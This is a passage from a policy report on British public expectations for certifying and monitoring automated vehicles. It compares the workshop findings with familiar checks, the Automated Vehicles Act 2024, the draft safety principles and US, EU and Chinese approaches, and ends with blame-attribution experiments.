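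Participants mostly used "independent" to mean free of any commercial interest in the vehicles. They were happy for government bodies to certify the vehicles, and named the Department for Transport, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency and the Vehicle Certification Agency. This is a more favourable view of government than most UK respondents expressed in the Driverless Futures survey. Perhaps people trust a testing agency more than they trust ministers. Participants may also have been polite about the department because it was paying for the workshops.

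The Department for Transport's *Great Self-Driving Exploration* (2023) says that the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, part of the department, aims to secure the technology's industrial and economic benefits as well as its safety. An official responsible for both could come under pressure to approve a vehicle whose safety is in doubt. Having vehicles certified by staff who are not responsible for promoting the industry would come closer to what participants asked for.

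### Checks that continue after approval

Participants expected enforcement to continue once vehicles were in service. One Leicester driver predicted that companies would put all their effort into an impressive launch and then let standards slip over the years. A Stirling driver wanted the company, a government agency and a neutral body all to monitor and audit the service.

Participants had specific ideas about what to monitor. Stirling non-drivers asked for regular data on incidents, malfunctions and errors. Rural drivers wanted to know what happens after a software update or when a vehicle loses its connection. Rural non-drivers wanted regular safety checks with public results and, if a fault appeared, a review of the whole system instead of just the affected vehicle. When facilitators pressed them to choose between measures, participants preferred those that tracked safety consistently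 over time.

As with near misses, the regulator would have to control the definitions. Reports would also have to identify the software version, so that the regulator could tell whether an update had caused a problem and which other vehicles were affected. A certificate should not automatically cover later versions of the software, because a major update could substantially change how the vehicle drives.

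The British framework meets some of these demands. Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles* explains that section 38 of the Act requires the Secretary of State to assess the fleet's performance every year, including whether it is consistent with the safety principles. The Act also provides for in-service monitoring and independent investigation. The Department for Transport's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026) announced permits for driverless passenger services and promised that their safety would be "independently assessed, monitored and enforced".

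The draft principles are less explicit. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous Vehicles Statement Of Safety Principles Consultation*, Clinch and Chamberlayne object that the draft does not expressly address data collection or monitoring and concentrates on the period before deployment. techUK wants the department to publish a map showing which part of the wider framework deals with each public concern. This would be useful, since few people will read several sets of regulations to find out who is checking the vehicles. But the map would show only that someone is responsible for the checks, and participants also wanted to see the results.

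Not everyone who supported the benchmark was willing to ride. When the researchers asked about an automated bus, most of the Stirling and rural drivers said they would wait for sufficient data. Several rural non-drivers would use it because they believed such systems would be thoroughly tested, and the Leicester groups were mostly positive. Some people wanted to know who would deal with disruptive passengers or other incidents on board. Urban drivers asked what people inside and outside the vehicle should do after an accident. A driving standard does not cover these matters, so operators would need separate rules for staffing and emergencies.

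### Control and monitoring in earlier exercises

Three earlier British exercises dealt less with evidence of safety and more with who should be in control.

| Workshops | Participants | Human control | Checking and regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five UK locations, 2018 | 158 | Divided over whether passengers should be able to take over | Black boxes, regular safety tests and a new regulator |
| Greater Manchester, 2019 | 57 | More comfortable with partial automation than with driverless taxis | More trust in government than in industry |
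| Alnwick, Manchester and Taunton, 2022 | 241 | Preferred private vehicles that share the driving with a human | Strong regulation from an early stage |
| Leicester, Stirling and Norfolk, reported in 2026 | 84 | Rural non-drivers wanted a human operator as a fail-safe | Independent certification and continuing enforcement |

*CAV public acceptability dialogue* (McCool, 2019) reports on the 2018 workshops on connected and automated vehicles (CAVs), which the consultancy Traverse ran for the government. Some participants found it reassuring that a passenger could take back control in an emergency. Others pointed out that the passenger might be drunk, unlicensed or absorbed in a book. Requiring passengers to be able to take over also raised a question of fairness, because they would need driving licences. That might exclude people with mobility problems, whom participants saw as the main beneficiaries.

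The local transport authority and a public participation charity brought Manchester residents together for a day. Involve's *Citizens' Conversation on Driverless Vehicles in Greater Manchester* (2019) found that 45 of the 57 were happy to use a vehicle at Level 2, 33 at Level 3 and 21 at Level 4. Those who preferred the lower levels often wanted a human driver who could take over. But at least one person chose Level 4 believing they could take over whenever they felt uneasy, although a Level 4 system may delay such a request. The figures therefore show how comfortable people were with their own understanding of the levels, which did not always match the engineering definitions.

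The people who attended the 2022 workshops spent three weeks on the subject and rode in automated vehicles. Both before and after, they were most likely to consider a private vehicle that shared responsibility with a human driver, because they wanted to retain some control. Yet their interest in automated public transport grew the most, and bus passengers already have no control over the driving. People may want control mainly in vehicles they think of as their own.

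In all four exercises, some participants wanted a human available to step in, but they disagreed about whether that should be the person in the vehicle. A stop button that also connected passengers to trained staff might suit many of them. It would not satisfy people who want to steer out of trouble themselves, and it would be of little use if staff did not answer.

Opinions on monitoring depended on what the data was about. The 2018 participants generally liked the idea of a black box that would show who was at fault in a crash. A specialist mentioned it in some groups, but participants in others thought of it themselves, so the support did not come only from the briefing. Participants still worried about where the data would go, what would happen if the box failed, and whether it would identify who was in the vehicle. In Manchester, 47 people thought individuals should control the use of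 their own data.

The 2026 participants wanted safety data to be openly available. They were asking about the performance of vehicles, not the movements of passengers, so this does not contradict the Manchester result. Regulators could publish records of collisions and malfunctions while withholding names and exact journeys. Protecting passengers' identities would be harder on a rural service with three regular passengers, where even the time of an incident might identify someone.

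Participants in the exercises disagreed more clearly about who should regulate. The 2018 participants proposed a new authority that would include public, private and charitable organisations, and some wanted it to be independent of government, whose ability and motives they doubted. The 2026 participants opposed involving anyone who stood to profit. The Manchester residents trusted government and non-profit organisations more than industry, but few trusted any of them "a lot". The groups at most tables still thought the transport industry had an important part in solving safety problems. Letting companies supply data and technical advice, but not vote on approvals, would accommodate most of these views.

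Missions Publiques coordinated the Manchester event as part of a series in cities around the world. The British conclusions may not hold elsewhere, particularly on trust. Participants in Manchester judged vehicles by a Highway Code and agencies they already knew. In a country where people expect officials to take bribes, a government certificate might do little to build trust.

### How the briefing shapes the answers

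A questionable point in the briefing can affect everything that follows. In the 2022 workshops, the most influential fact was that human error contributes to a high percentage of collisions. From then on, participants broadly accepted that automated vehicles could improve road safety. But the statistic shows only that there are many human errors to remove, not how many new errors the software would make.

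The 2018 participants assumed that an automated vehicle needs a constant connection to work, and worried about what would happen if the network failed. McCool thinks the assumption probably came from the dialogue's focus on "connected" vehicles, and notes that nobody confirmed or corrected it. Remote assistance does need a connection, but a vehicle may be able to drive or stop safely without one. A regulator who took the participants' concern literally might require better network coverage, when it would be more useful to require vehicles to respond safely to losing the signal.

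Specialists also changed what people worried about. Participants who spoke to someone familiar with insurance felt reassured about liability, while those who had no chance to do so remained concerned. Some participants noticed that they couldn't check the specialists' answers. The organisers also asked the groups what they would like to tell the government, and McCool suspects this led the groups to focus on what government should do. The 2026 workshops were also for a government department, which may partly explain why participants saw setting the standard as the government's job.

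Organisers can reduce these effects. In 2018, the reviewers of the materials included representatives of carmakers and a road safety charity, and the Manchester residents heard from people with different views about driverless vehicles. Assigning groups at random to different briefings would be a better test. If half of the 2026 groups had not seen the graph of driving quality, the researchers could have measured how much of the rise in support came from it.

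These groups were too small to show how common a view is in Britain. There were only 14 non-drivers from Stirling, so one or two persuasive people could have shaped what looks like a local opinion. Recruitment can also favour enthusiasts. The 2018 organisers tried to avoid this by advertising the subject only as the future of transport, but people in the 2022 workshops were more optimistic about technology from the start than the other groups surveyed. The same people can also give different impressions, as in 2018, when participants were fairly positive when voting but talked mostly about their concerns.

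Participants in the 2026 study said they expected to demand far more proof before deployment than after it, once the vehicles had become familiar. But experience does not always reassure people. In 2018, riding in an automated car with a safety driver made full automation seem further away, and in 2022, unexpected emergency stops left some passengers unimpressed.

Participants expected to need less evidence over time, but they wanted the safety benchmark to stay the same or rise. A regulator should therefore not collect less data just because fewer people ask to see it. The driver who predicted that companies would let standards slip was worried about the years after launch, when the public would no longer pay much attention.

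## The existing systems people compare with, and their legal counterparts

People who have never ridden in an automated vehicle tend to judge it by checks they already know. In the Department for Transport's 2026 workshops, participants mentioned the driving test, the advanced driving test, driving instructors, the MOT (the annual inspection of older cars), planes and the star ratings on Uber. Participants in the 2018 workshops liked the idea of a black box, which some British drivers already have from their insurers. Most respondents to the RoAD survey wanted an independent body to investigate accidents, as already happens with planes, ships and trains.

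These systems check different things at different intervals, so someone thinking of planes expects something quite different from someone thinking of the MOT. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* contains a rough counterpart to nearly all of them. Ministers have yet to supply much of the detail, which will come in secondary legislation and guidance, as Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets* explains. They aim to have the whole framework working in 2027.

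| Familiar system | Who checks, and how often | Usual consequence of failure | Nearest counterpart in the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving test | Government examiner, once | No licence | Authorisation |
| Advanced test | Examiner from a road safety charity, by choice | None in law | The "careful and competent" standard |
| MOT | Approved garage, yearly from the car's third year | Fine for using the car | The answerable company's continuing duty; annual fleet assessment |
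| Aviation | Regulator, before approval and regularly afterwards | Grounding | Authorisation; operator licence |
| Star ratings | Passengers, after each trip | Driver may lose work | None |
| Black-box insurance | Insurer, continuously | Higher premium or cancelled policy | Duties to share data; sanctions |
| Accident investigation | Government specialists, after serious accidents | Safety recommendations | Statutory incident inspectors |

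### The driving test and authorisation

The practical driving test in Britain takes about 40 minutes. A government examiner checks the candidate's eyesight, watches them drive on ordinary roads, and fails anyone who makes one serious mistake or more than 15 minor ones. Most people who pass never take it again. One Leicester driver told the Department for Transport's researchers that "careful and competent" should be a starting point for automated vehicles, as the test is for people. A Stirling driver questioned whether passing the test shows that someone is careful, asking, "When you pass your test you are competent, but not careful?"

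A short driving test is useful because the examiner can assume that a person who passes has many abilities the test doesn't check. A person who can read a number plate and turn right across traffic can almost certainly tell a child from a picture of a child on the back of a bus. Software may not have the same combination of abilities. It could park perfectly and still make a mistake no learner would make, so an examiner would have to check many things that are not worth checking in a human.

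The comparison with a driving test fails most seriously when the software changes. An examiner who overlooks a dangerous habit licenses one dangerous driver, but the same software may run in thousands of vehicles. The company can replace it in all of them at once, so vehicles that passed the test last month may drive differently today.

Suppose an update introduces a fault that causes a dangerous mistake on one trip in 10,000. An inspector who rides along for ten trips has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it, and even a thousand test trips would miss it about nine times out of ten. If 5,000 vehicles each make 20 trips a day, the mistake will happen about ten times on the first day. Simulation allows far more test trips, but only through situations that somebody thought to simulate. But once somebody finds the fault, the company can correct every vehicle overnight, while nobody can correct a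 bad habit that quickly in all the human drivers who share it.

Authorisation is the Act's counterpart to the driving test. The Secretary of State may authorise a single vehicle or a whole type if it can travel autonomously and do so "safely" and "legally". Safely means to an acceptably safe standard, and legally means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so neither requires perfection. The authorisation must also specify the places and circumstances in which the vehicle meets these requirements. It is therefore narrower than a driving licence, which lets someone who learned in a quiet town in summer drive through central London in the snow.

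According to the Department for Transport's consultation on the draft safety principles, the agency that tests drivers and the agency that approves vehicles have adapted the driving examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles. They will use it first to assess applications for commercial pilot schemes, and the department expects it to help with authorisation later. Trained examiners should be good at noticing problems such as hesitation at a roundabout or a vehicle passing too close to a cyclist, but their assessment can't replace the analysis of software and of large numbers of simulated trips.

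Part 1 of the Act has no specific rule on how much a company may change the software before the vehicle needs a new assessment. Ministers could set one through the conditions they may attach to an authorisation. They must also define each vehicle type, aiming for the original assessment to apply equally to every vehicle of that type. A vehicle with very different software arguably no longer fits the definition, but companies have an incentive to argue otherwise, so the regulations should settle this before a dispute arises.

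### The advanced test and the driving instructor

Road safety charities run voluntary advanced driving tests, and one charity, RoSPA, retests its members every three years. Driving instructors have to pass a harder driving test than learners do, and a government examiner watches them teach at least once every four years. Instructors who repeatedly fail this check can lose their registration.

One Leicester participant in the Department for Transport's workshops, who had taught driving for 22 years, thought "the benchmark for AVs should be the equivalent of an experienced driving instructor". Leicester non-drivers also named instructors as a model. Another participant suggested the advanced test because candidates do their utmost to pass while someone supervises and scores them, and others liked the idea. Some Stirling drivers thought that even this sort of skill would leave out the experience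 a person gains in 30 years on the road, which a good 17-year-old does not yet have.

An advanced driving test shows how people drive when they are trying hard, and many drive less carefully afterwards. Software is not affected by fatigue or the wish to impress an examiner, so its test performance is a better guide to how it will drive later in similar conditions. But the company can tune the software for the test. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Examiners of automated vehicles should therefore choose routes without telling the company, and compare the results with records from ordinary trips.

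The Netherlands has come close to what the instructor asked for. The Department for Transport reports that the Dutch vehicle authority is considering how to assess systems that keep a car in its lane. The authority defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Britain has no such definition, and workshop participants disagreed widely about how high the standard is. With the Dutch definition, a regulator could send a group of qualified people and an automated vehicle along the same roads and compare them. This would show a good deal about everyday driving, but little about emergencies that a driver might meet once in ten years.

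### The MOT and the company that answers for the vehicle

An MOT test checks a car's brakes, tyres, lights, steering, seat belts and emissions, among other things. A car has its first MOT at three years old and another every year after that, and driving without a valid certificate can lead to a fine of up to £1,000. Private garages carry out the tests under government supervision. In the Department for Transport's workshops, Leicester drivers mentioned the MOT when they asked for vehicles to be in good condition. Rural drivers wanted clear rules on who has to maintain the vehicles, including who keeps the sensors clean.

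Yearly inspection suits parts that wear out slowly. A tyre loses its tread over many months, whereas mud can cover a camera in an afternoon and a minor bump can knock a sensor out of line. Software can become unsuitable without wearing out, when a company updates it or the roads change. Three years is also a long wait for a driverless taxi's first inspection, because by then the taxi may have travelled as far as many private cars do in their lifetime.

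Councils often inspect ordinary taxis more frequently. But the Act exempts driverless passenger services with a permit from taxi law, so the permits would need their own inspection conditions.

Instead of a yearly check, the Act requires every authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the self-driving test. The company must be of good repute, financially sound and capable of doing the job. Continuous responsibility suits sensors and software much better than an annual garage inspection, but somebody outside the company still has to check whether it is keeping the vehicle safe.

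Owners keep some responsibility too. A user-in-charge commits an offence by using an automated vehicle if it would be obvious to "a competent and careful user", when switching the system on, that the vehicle's condition makes it dangerous. A smashed sensor hanging off the roof would be obvious, but a camera misaligned by two degrees would not. Only the vehicle's own diagnostics could reveal a fault like the misaligned camera, so an inspection would have to test whether those diagnostics work.

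The Act's closest equivalent to a yearly check is the annual fleet assessment. The Secretary of State must publish conclusions for each 12-month period, starting with the month in which the first authorisation takes effect. Unlike an MOT, this assessment covers the whole fleet, so an average can hide one company's poor record. Suppose one company accounts for 5% of the distance driven and crashes three times as often as the others. The average crash rate would be only 10% higher than if that company matched the others, and the difference could easily look like chance. The public should therefore see results for each company and each software version, but the Act doesn't expressly require either.

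### Planes, airlines and licensed operators

A Leicester non-driver in the Department for Transport's workshops explained why people ask for more evidence about automated vehicles than about planes. With planes, the non-driver said, "You just trust in all the past generations and everything that's happened beforehand." One participant assumed that all public transport is safe.

Aviation involves many checks that passengers never see. A regulator approves the design of each type of aircraft, licenses the airline, and requires regular reviews of every plane's condition. Airline pilots return to a simulator about every six months, where an examiner tests them on engine failures and other emergencies they may never face in the air. If something is wrong, the regulator can ground one plane, an airline's whole fleet, or every aircraft of a type.

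Even aviation oversight can fail in ways very relevant to automated vehicles. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people after flight-control software, acting on a faulty sensor reading, repeatedly pushed their noses down. Every aircraft of the type had the same software. The American regulator had let Boeing's own employees do part of the certification work, and regulators around the world grounded the type only after the second crash. People who want automated vehicles regulated like aircraft should want the grounding power and the emergency drills, but also more independent certification than Boeing's regulator required.

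Automated driving differs from aviation in ways that limit the comparison. Air traffic controllers keep airliners far apart, and two trained pilots can take over from the automation, often with minutes to think. A driverless taxi passes within a metre of cyclists, and there may be nobody on board who can drive. There are also no earlier generations of driverless taxis on which people can base their trust, whereas aviation earned its reputation through decades of investigations whose results anyone could read.

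The licensed no-user-in-charge operator is the Act's closest counterpart to an airline. It is a company that oversees journeys on which nobody in the vehicle needs to be ready to drive. It has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during those journeys, and must meet the same tests of repute, finances and competence as the company that answers for the vehicle. The Act allows ministers to set up this licensing scheme but does not require them to. However, without a licensed operator, using a vehicle with nobody in a position to control it would be an offence, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if the vehicle kills someone. Driverless services could therefore hardly start without the scheme.

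The answerable company and the operator may be the same company or two different ones. Suppose they are different, and a vehicle stops illegally on a tram line because a sensor has failed and the operator's remote staff ignore the alert. The answerable company escapes a sanction for the infraction only if the operator's breach "wholly" caused it. Because the sensor failure also contributed, the Secretary of State could act against the answerable company for the infraction and against the operator for breaking its licence requirements. The rule is sensible because neither company gains much by blaming the other.

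### Star ratings and people outside the vehicle

Uber passengers rate their driver out of five after a trip, and a driver with a low average may lose access to the app. The Department for Transport found that Leicester drivers thought an average of many ratings would be more reliable than individual stories. Stirling non-drivers saw ratings as a basic expectation once a service was running. Participants were warier of recommendations from friends and the press, and one rural non-driver wanted to know what magazines "are being paid" to praise a vehicle.

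An operator can learn a lot from passenger ratings about jerky braking, dirty seats and confusing pick-up points, but ratings are poor evidence of safety. Hardly any trips end in a crash, so a vehicle with a serious fault could collect thousands of five-star reviews before the fault hurt anybody. Passengers may also be looking at their phones when the vehicle frightens a cyclist, who is the better witness but can't leave a rating. A passenger in a hurry might even give a higher rating because of overtaking that the cyclist found dangerous.

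The Act does not provide for customer ratings, but it gives people outside the vehicle some indirect influence. Ministers may require police forces, councils and Transport for London to report incidents that might call for enforcement. Services that resemble taxis also need local consent. The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) sets out criteria for giving that consent. Several of them, such as congestion, accessibility and passenger safeguarding, have little to do with how the vehicle drives. Most of these are things that people notice but a driving examiner would not test. A public reporting line, with a vehicle number large enough to read from the pavement, would help councils learn about them.

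### Black boxes, immunity and sanctions

Some British insurers, especially those that cover young drivers, fit a device or use a phone app that records speed, braking, cornering and the time of each trip. They may charge careful drivers less, and may raise a reckless driver's premium or cancel the policy. Of the familiar systems, this is the closest to continuous monitoring, and it lets insurers act on small signs of danger without waiting for a crash.

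The person who pays the premium for a private automated car can't make the software corner more gently, so a higher premium would only push them to sell the car or use it less. Insurance would work better where the company responsible for the driving pays, because that company can correct the fault. The measurements would also need to change. Hard braking by a teenager often means they weren't looking ahead, but an automated vehicle might brake hard because it detected a child early or mistook a shadow for one.

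Insurers also need to know who or what was driving. The Act allows regulations that require companies to share data with insurers, as long as they specify the purpose. According to Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), access to this data was still one of the most significant open questions for insurers in late September.

Human drivers also face penalty points. Twelve points within three years normally mean disqualification, which removes a bad driver from the road and warns others. When an authorised system is driving, the user-in-charge is generally immune from these penalties. They must still be qualified and fit to drive, and they remain liable for unpaid tolls, leaving the car where it is not allowed, and interfering with the equipment so that it works outside its authorised conditions.

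Points would not make much sense for software anyway. If each vehicle had its own licence, a company could take one vehicle off the road and leave thousands of others driving in exactly the same way. If the whole fleet shared one licence, twelve points might be gone by lunchtime. The Act therefore lets the Secretary of State choose from several responses to a traffic infraction, which it defines as anything that would be an offence, or lead to a penalty charge, if a person had been in control:

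- A compliance notice orders the company to do something that makes similar infractions less likely.
- A redress notice orders it to make up for loss, damage, inconvenience or even "annoyance" to road users. A company whose vehicles kept stopping illegally across a junction might owe something although nobody was hurt.
- A monetary penalty can grow daily if the company fails to meet a continuing requirement, and ministers may link the maximum to turnover.
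- The Secretary of State can change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. A single infraction is enough in law, so everything depends on how ministers use their discretion.

If a vehicle's authorisation were suspended, a person reading a newspaper in the driving seat would lose the immunity that made this legally safe. The Act protects anybody who could not reasonably have known about the suspension. It also requires ministers to make it less likely that people will be unaware of one. A dashboard message would be the obvious way to do this.

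Companies face heavier penalties for hiding a danger than for the infraction itself. Giving the regulator false safety information, or failing to provide required information, can lead to five years in prison for those responsible, or up to 14 years if someone dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident the information would have warned about. A company may have to nominate someone to be responsible for the information, and that person can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable precautions. Senior managers who agree to the concealment are also liable. This emphasis is sensible because a regulator can deal with a fault it knows about. It may disappoint people who want punishment, because a company that honestly reports a fatal software error could face nothing worse than civil sanctions under the Act.

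### Investigators who do not assign blame

Britain has specialist investigators for air, marine and rail accidents. They establish why an accident happened and recommend changes, but leave blame and compensation to the courts. People talk more freely to investigators who aren't trying to prosecute them. If investigators find that a pilot made an error, they still have to ask what made the error likely.

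The Act requires the Secretary of State to appoint at least one inspector of automated vehicle incidents with the same kind of role. Inspectors can demand records, search premises under a warrant, and forbid anyone to alter evidence. They can interview a witness before the police do, although regulations may limit this. They can also investigate incidents that could have caused harm but didn't, such as near misses. Inspectors may report facts from which readers can infer blame, but must not give an opinion on it.

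A separate part of the Act deals with enforcement. The Secretary of State must arrange to identify incidents that might justify a sanction, find out their causes, and decide what to do. This division suits what the public asked for. Most RoAD respondents linked trust both to finding causes and to finding someone responsible. A single team would find it hard to do both jobs well, because an engineer whose answers might help to convict a colleague has good reason to consult a lawyer before giving them.

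The comparison with aviation weakens as fleets grow. Airliner crashes are so rare that investigators can spend a year or more on each. British police record around 100,000 road collisions with injuries every year, and if automated vehicles did a large share of the driving, inspectors could examine only a small sample of their incidents. They would do better to look for patterns, such as six vehicles in different towns that all braked too late for the same kind of trailer. A recommendation could then take effect much faster than in aviation, since a company might correct its whole fleet within days.

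The inspectors will also be only partly independent, because they will be civil servants appointed by the Secretary of State, who also authorises the vehicles. An inspector may have to conclude that the department should never have approved a vehicle. This arrangement can work. Britain's air accident investigators also belong to the Department for Transport and have a strong reputation for independence, partly because they publish their reports. For automated vehicles, the Act leaves publication to regulations that ministers are not required to make.

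### The draft statement of safety principles

Authorisation cannot begin until a statement of safety principles takes effect. The government consulted on a draft from 17 June to 9 September 2026. The statement will guide the Secretary of State in deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely.

According to the Department for Transport, the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, which reviewed the law for the government, suggested three possible standards before "careful and competent" was chosen: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. When the previous government proposed the "competent and careful" standard, 56% of respondents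 supported it and 39% opposed it.

The department rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Early fleets will be too small to produce statistically reliable results, crash risk varies between kinds of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Crash figures also arrive too late to inform the decision to authorise a vehicle. These are good reasons not to make approval depend on a number, but much weaker reasons to do without one later, when the Secretary of State is assessing a large fleet that has been on the road for years.

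Most of the principles describe behaviour, so examiners can test vehicles against them before approval. The department believes that if each vehicle behaves as a careful and competent driver would, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will become safer. This prediction could be wrong, because a vehicle could satisfy an examiner on every ordinary manoeuvre and still have rare failures that cancel out the benefit, which only monitoring after approval would show.

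The draft statement leaves out several things that the public raised. The Department for Transport says that cyber security, the ability to explain a vehicle's decisions, software updates, and cooperation with investigations belong elsewhere in the framework. It says the same about the handover from the system to a person, which worried most respondents to the Driverless Futures survey. Keeping the statement short is reasonable, but the department decided this before publishing detailed rules on the missing subjects, so nobody could check whether those rules would fill the gaps.

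Clinch and Chamberlayne, lawyers at the firm Stewarts, object that the draft principles omit cyber security and are too soft in places. Under the draft principles, vehicles should "seek to minimise" risk. The lawyers would require active steps to minimise it, although they accept that this may be too ambitious at first. They also argue that being "considerate around" pedestrians and cyclists sounds weaker than the careful and competent standard. They have a point, since a considerate driver can still fail to see a pedestrian. They also want the principles to cover people on scooters and similar small vehicles, which the Highway Code does not yet recognise.

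Industry bodies were more positive about the draft. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from the association for transport technology, calls it a "strong and sensible foundation". techUK also supports it, but wants more guidance and asks the department to apply the principles flexibly and in context. Flexibility matters because the first principle requires vehicles to follow traffic law and the Highway Code. Read strictly, it would forbid even a sensible breach, such as one needed to pass a fallen tree. Few of the British public accept such breaches, so any flexibility will need published examples, or people may think that regulators are making excuses for the companies.

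The statement was not yet final in October 2026. According to techUK, the department must analyse the responses and Parliament must then approve the text. The government also still has to consult the public on the rest of the framework. In late September, Mondaq expected that consultation soon, but techUK now expects it around the turn of the year. That leaves little time to settle the rules on data, updates and operators if the whole framework is to work in 2027.

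### Approval before sale or recall afterwards

Under a 1966 law, manufacturers in the United States certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and can then sell them without federal authorisation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys and tests some models, investigates suspected defects, and can order a recall, which requires the manufacturer to correct the fault for free. States can add their own requirements, as California does with permits for driverless vehicles.

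The federal standards mostly concern equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. They include no requirement for how well a vehicle must drive, because regulators assumed that a licensed person would be driving. A company can therefore truthfully certify that a driverless car meets every standard even if the car is bad at detecting pedestrians. NHTSA could still treat that as a defect, but it would first need evidence, some of which may come from crashes in which the car hit people.

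Britain requires a company to show that its vehicle is safe before it goes into service, whereas American federal law leaves the regulator to show afterwards that something is wrong. Prior approval can keep a safe vehicle off the road while officials examine it, and if the vehicle would have driven better than people do, each month of delay may lead to avoidable deaths. A regulator that has approved a vehicle may also be slow to admit a mistake. Relying on recalls lets companies improve their vehicles quickly, and a software recall may not require a visit to a garage. But a fault may be discovered only when it injures someone, and other road users never agreed to take that risk.

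Participants in the British workshops clearly preferred prior approval, since none of them wanted companies to "mark their own homework", as the Department for Transport's researchers put it. Americans may feel less strongly, since in the Driverless Futures survey they were more open to regulation by the companies themselves. The practical difference between the systems is smaller than it sounds, because a British official will also depend heavily on tests and records that the company supplies. But the official can refuse permission if the evidence isn't good enough.

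On 3 September 2026, the US Department of Transportation published a strategy for automated vehicles that runs to 2030. Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* (2026) describes it as non-binding guidance. NHTSA will continue its defect investigations, recalls and oversight of crash reports. The department also plans to modernise standards written for human drivers and to process exemptions from them faster. Il Messaggero's *Usa, Dipartimento Trasporti lavora su future norme per veicoli a guida autonoma* gives the example of windscreen wipers, which are of little use to a vehicle that relies on sensors. Until the rules change, a driverless vehicle must have the equipment the standards require unless its manufacturer gets an exemption.

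The most important promise, as dpa-AFX's *US Automated Vehicles National Strategy Unveiled* (2026) reports, is to write "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency". A competency standard would fill the gap in the federal rules by requiring manufacturers to certify how the vehicle drives as well as what equipment it has, though they would still certify it themselves. Il Messaggero describes the plan as a very general course rather than a specific route, and much depends on what the department eventually counts as competent. A test with twenty known scenarios, for example, would be easy to enforce, but manufacturers could easily prepare for it.

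The first proposals since then concern lights. According to Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*, NHTSA wants to stop requiring manual controls, such as indicator switches, in vehicles that only software can drive. It would also set a common design for cyan lamps that show when an automated system is driving. The lamps would meet the public's wish for clear labelling, but they would be optional. One member of the public warned NHTSA that drivers might cut in front of a marked vehicle because they expect it to give way. That is a reason to study the lamps in traffic before making them compulsory.

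The European Union's approach is closer to Britain's. Regulation 2018/858 requires a national authority to approve a type of vehicle before sale, and Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 adds requirements for fully automated vehicles, including an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety. China also requires permission, but grants it through pilot projects. In a November 2023 notice, four government departments invited manufacturers to apply jointly with the organisations that would use the vehicles, and confined approved vehicles to designated areas of the participating cities. A pilot limits the number of people at risk while officials learn, but good results on the selected roads are weaker evidence of how the vehicles would perform elsewhere.

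### Expectations that no current regime meets

Some workshop participants asked about software updates, but neither the British Act nor American federal law guarantees that anyone outside the company will examine a major update before it reaches the public. Examining every small correction would be impractical and could delay urgent repairs. Under a workable rule, the company would declare each update, the regulator would decide which ones need new tests, and the riskier ones would go to a small number of vehicles first.

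Participants also wanted the evidence to be open to everyone, but the Act partly restricts access to it. The Secretary of State must publish conclusions about the fleet, but not the data behind them. Passing on information that a company has supplied under the Act can be a criminal offence unless regulations or another law allow it, and that permission normally doesn't cover disclosures that would harm someone's commercial interests. Since news of a dangerous fault would almost always harm the company's commercial interests, the regulations should expressly allow officials to publish safety records. Companies could still keep their source code and designs secret.

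Most people also want companies to be able to explain what their vehicles do. The draft principles omit this, and no rule yet defines what would count as an explanation. A log of what the vehicle detected, predicted and did would be enough for many crash investigations. It might not satisfy a bereaved family who want to know why the vehicle acted as it did, and engineers cannot always explain that when the software learned to drive from data.

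The public's safety standard is also higher than any regulator's, and workshop participants did not want the benchmark to fall over time. The Act lets ministers revise the statement of safety principles but doesn't require them to raise the standard as the technology improves. The first version needs a vote in both Houses of Parliament, while a revision takes effect after 40 days unless either House objects. Ministers could therefore weaken the principles without a vote, as long as they still aimed for the level of a careful and competent driver.

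## Experiments on whom people blame when supervision fails

British law specifies in advance who is responsible for much of what an automated vehicle does, and it usually protects the person in the driving seat while the system is driving. A driver who supervises partial automation does not have this protection. After a crash, prosecutors, jurors and newspaper readers must decide how much to blame the driver and how much to blame the company.

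Psychologists study these judgements with short written stories called vignettes. The experimenter randomly assigns each participant one version of a crash, and the versions differ in a single detail, such as whether the driver was looking at the road. Participants usually rate the driver, the vehicle and the manufacturer separately, so they can hold more than one of them fully responsible.

### Drivers who could not react in time

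Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people are more lenient towards a driver whom automation has made less able to respond. They recruited 250 people with driving licences, about 50 for each of five versions of a scenario, and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. In every version, a driver called Robyn supervises a car that has driven itself without trouble for a long time. The car meets a situation it cannot handle and signals Robyn to take over immediately, but Robyn does not, and the car crashes.

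Robyn was either paying full attention, deliberately distracted (looking for a podcast or reading the news on the car's screen), or distracted by a wandering mind (thinking about dinner or daydreaming about a holiday).

Participants rated Robyn as much less aware of the situation when distracted (about 34 out of 100 in the fitted model) than when attentive (about 81). Those who rated awareness lower also rated Robyn's ability to take control lower. But their ratings of Robyn's ability had no significant effect on how much they blamed Robyn. The estimated effect was 0.07 points more blame for each point of ability, with a 99% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.23. At the lower end of that interval, a fully able Robyn would receive only 7 points less blame than a helpless one. Most of the interval corresponds to more blame for a more able driver.

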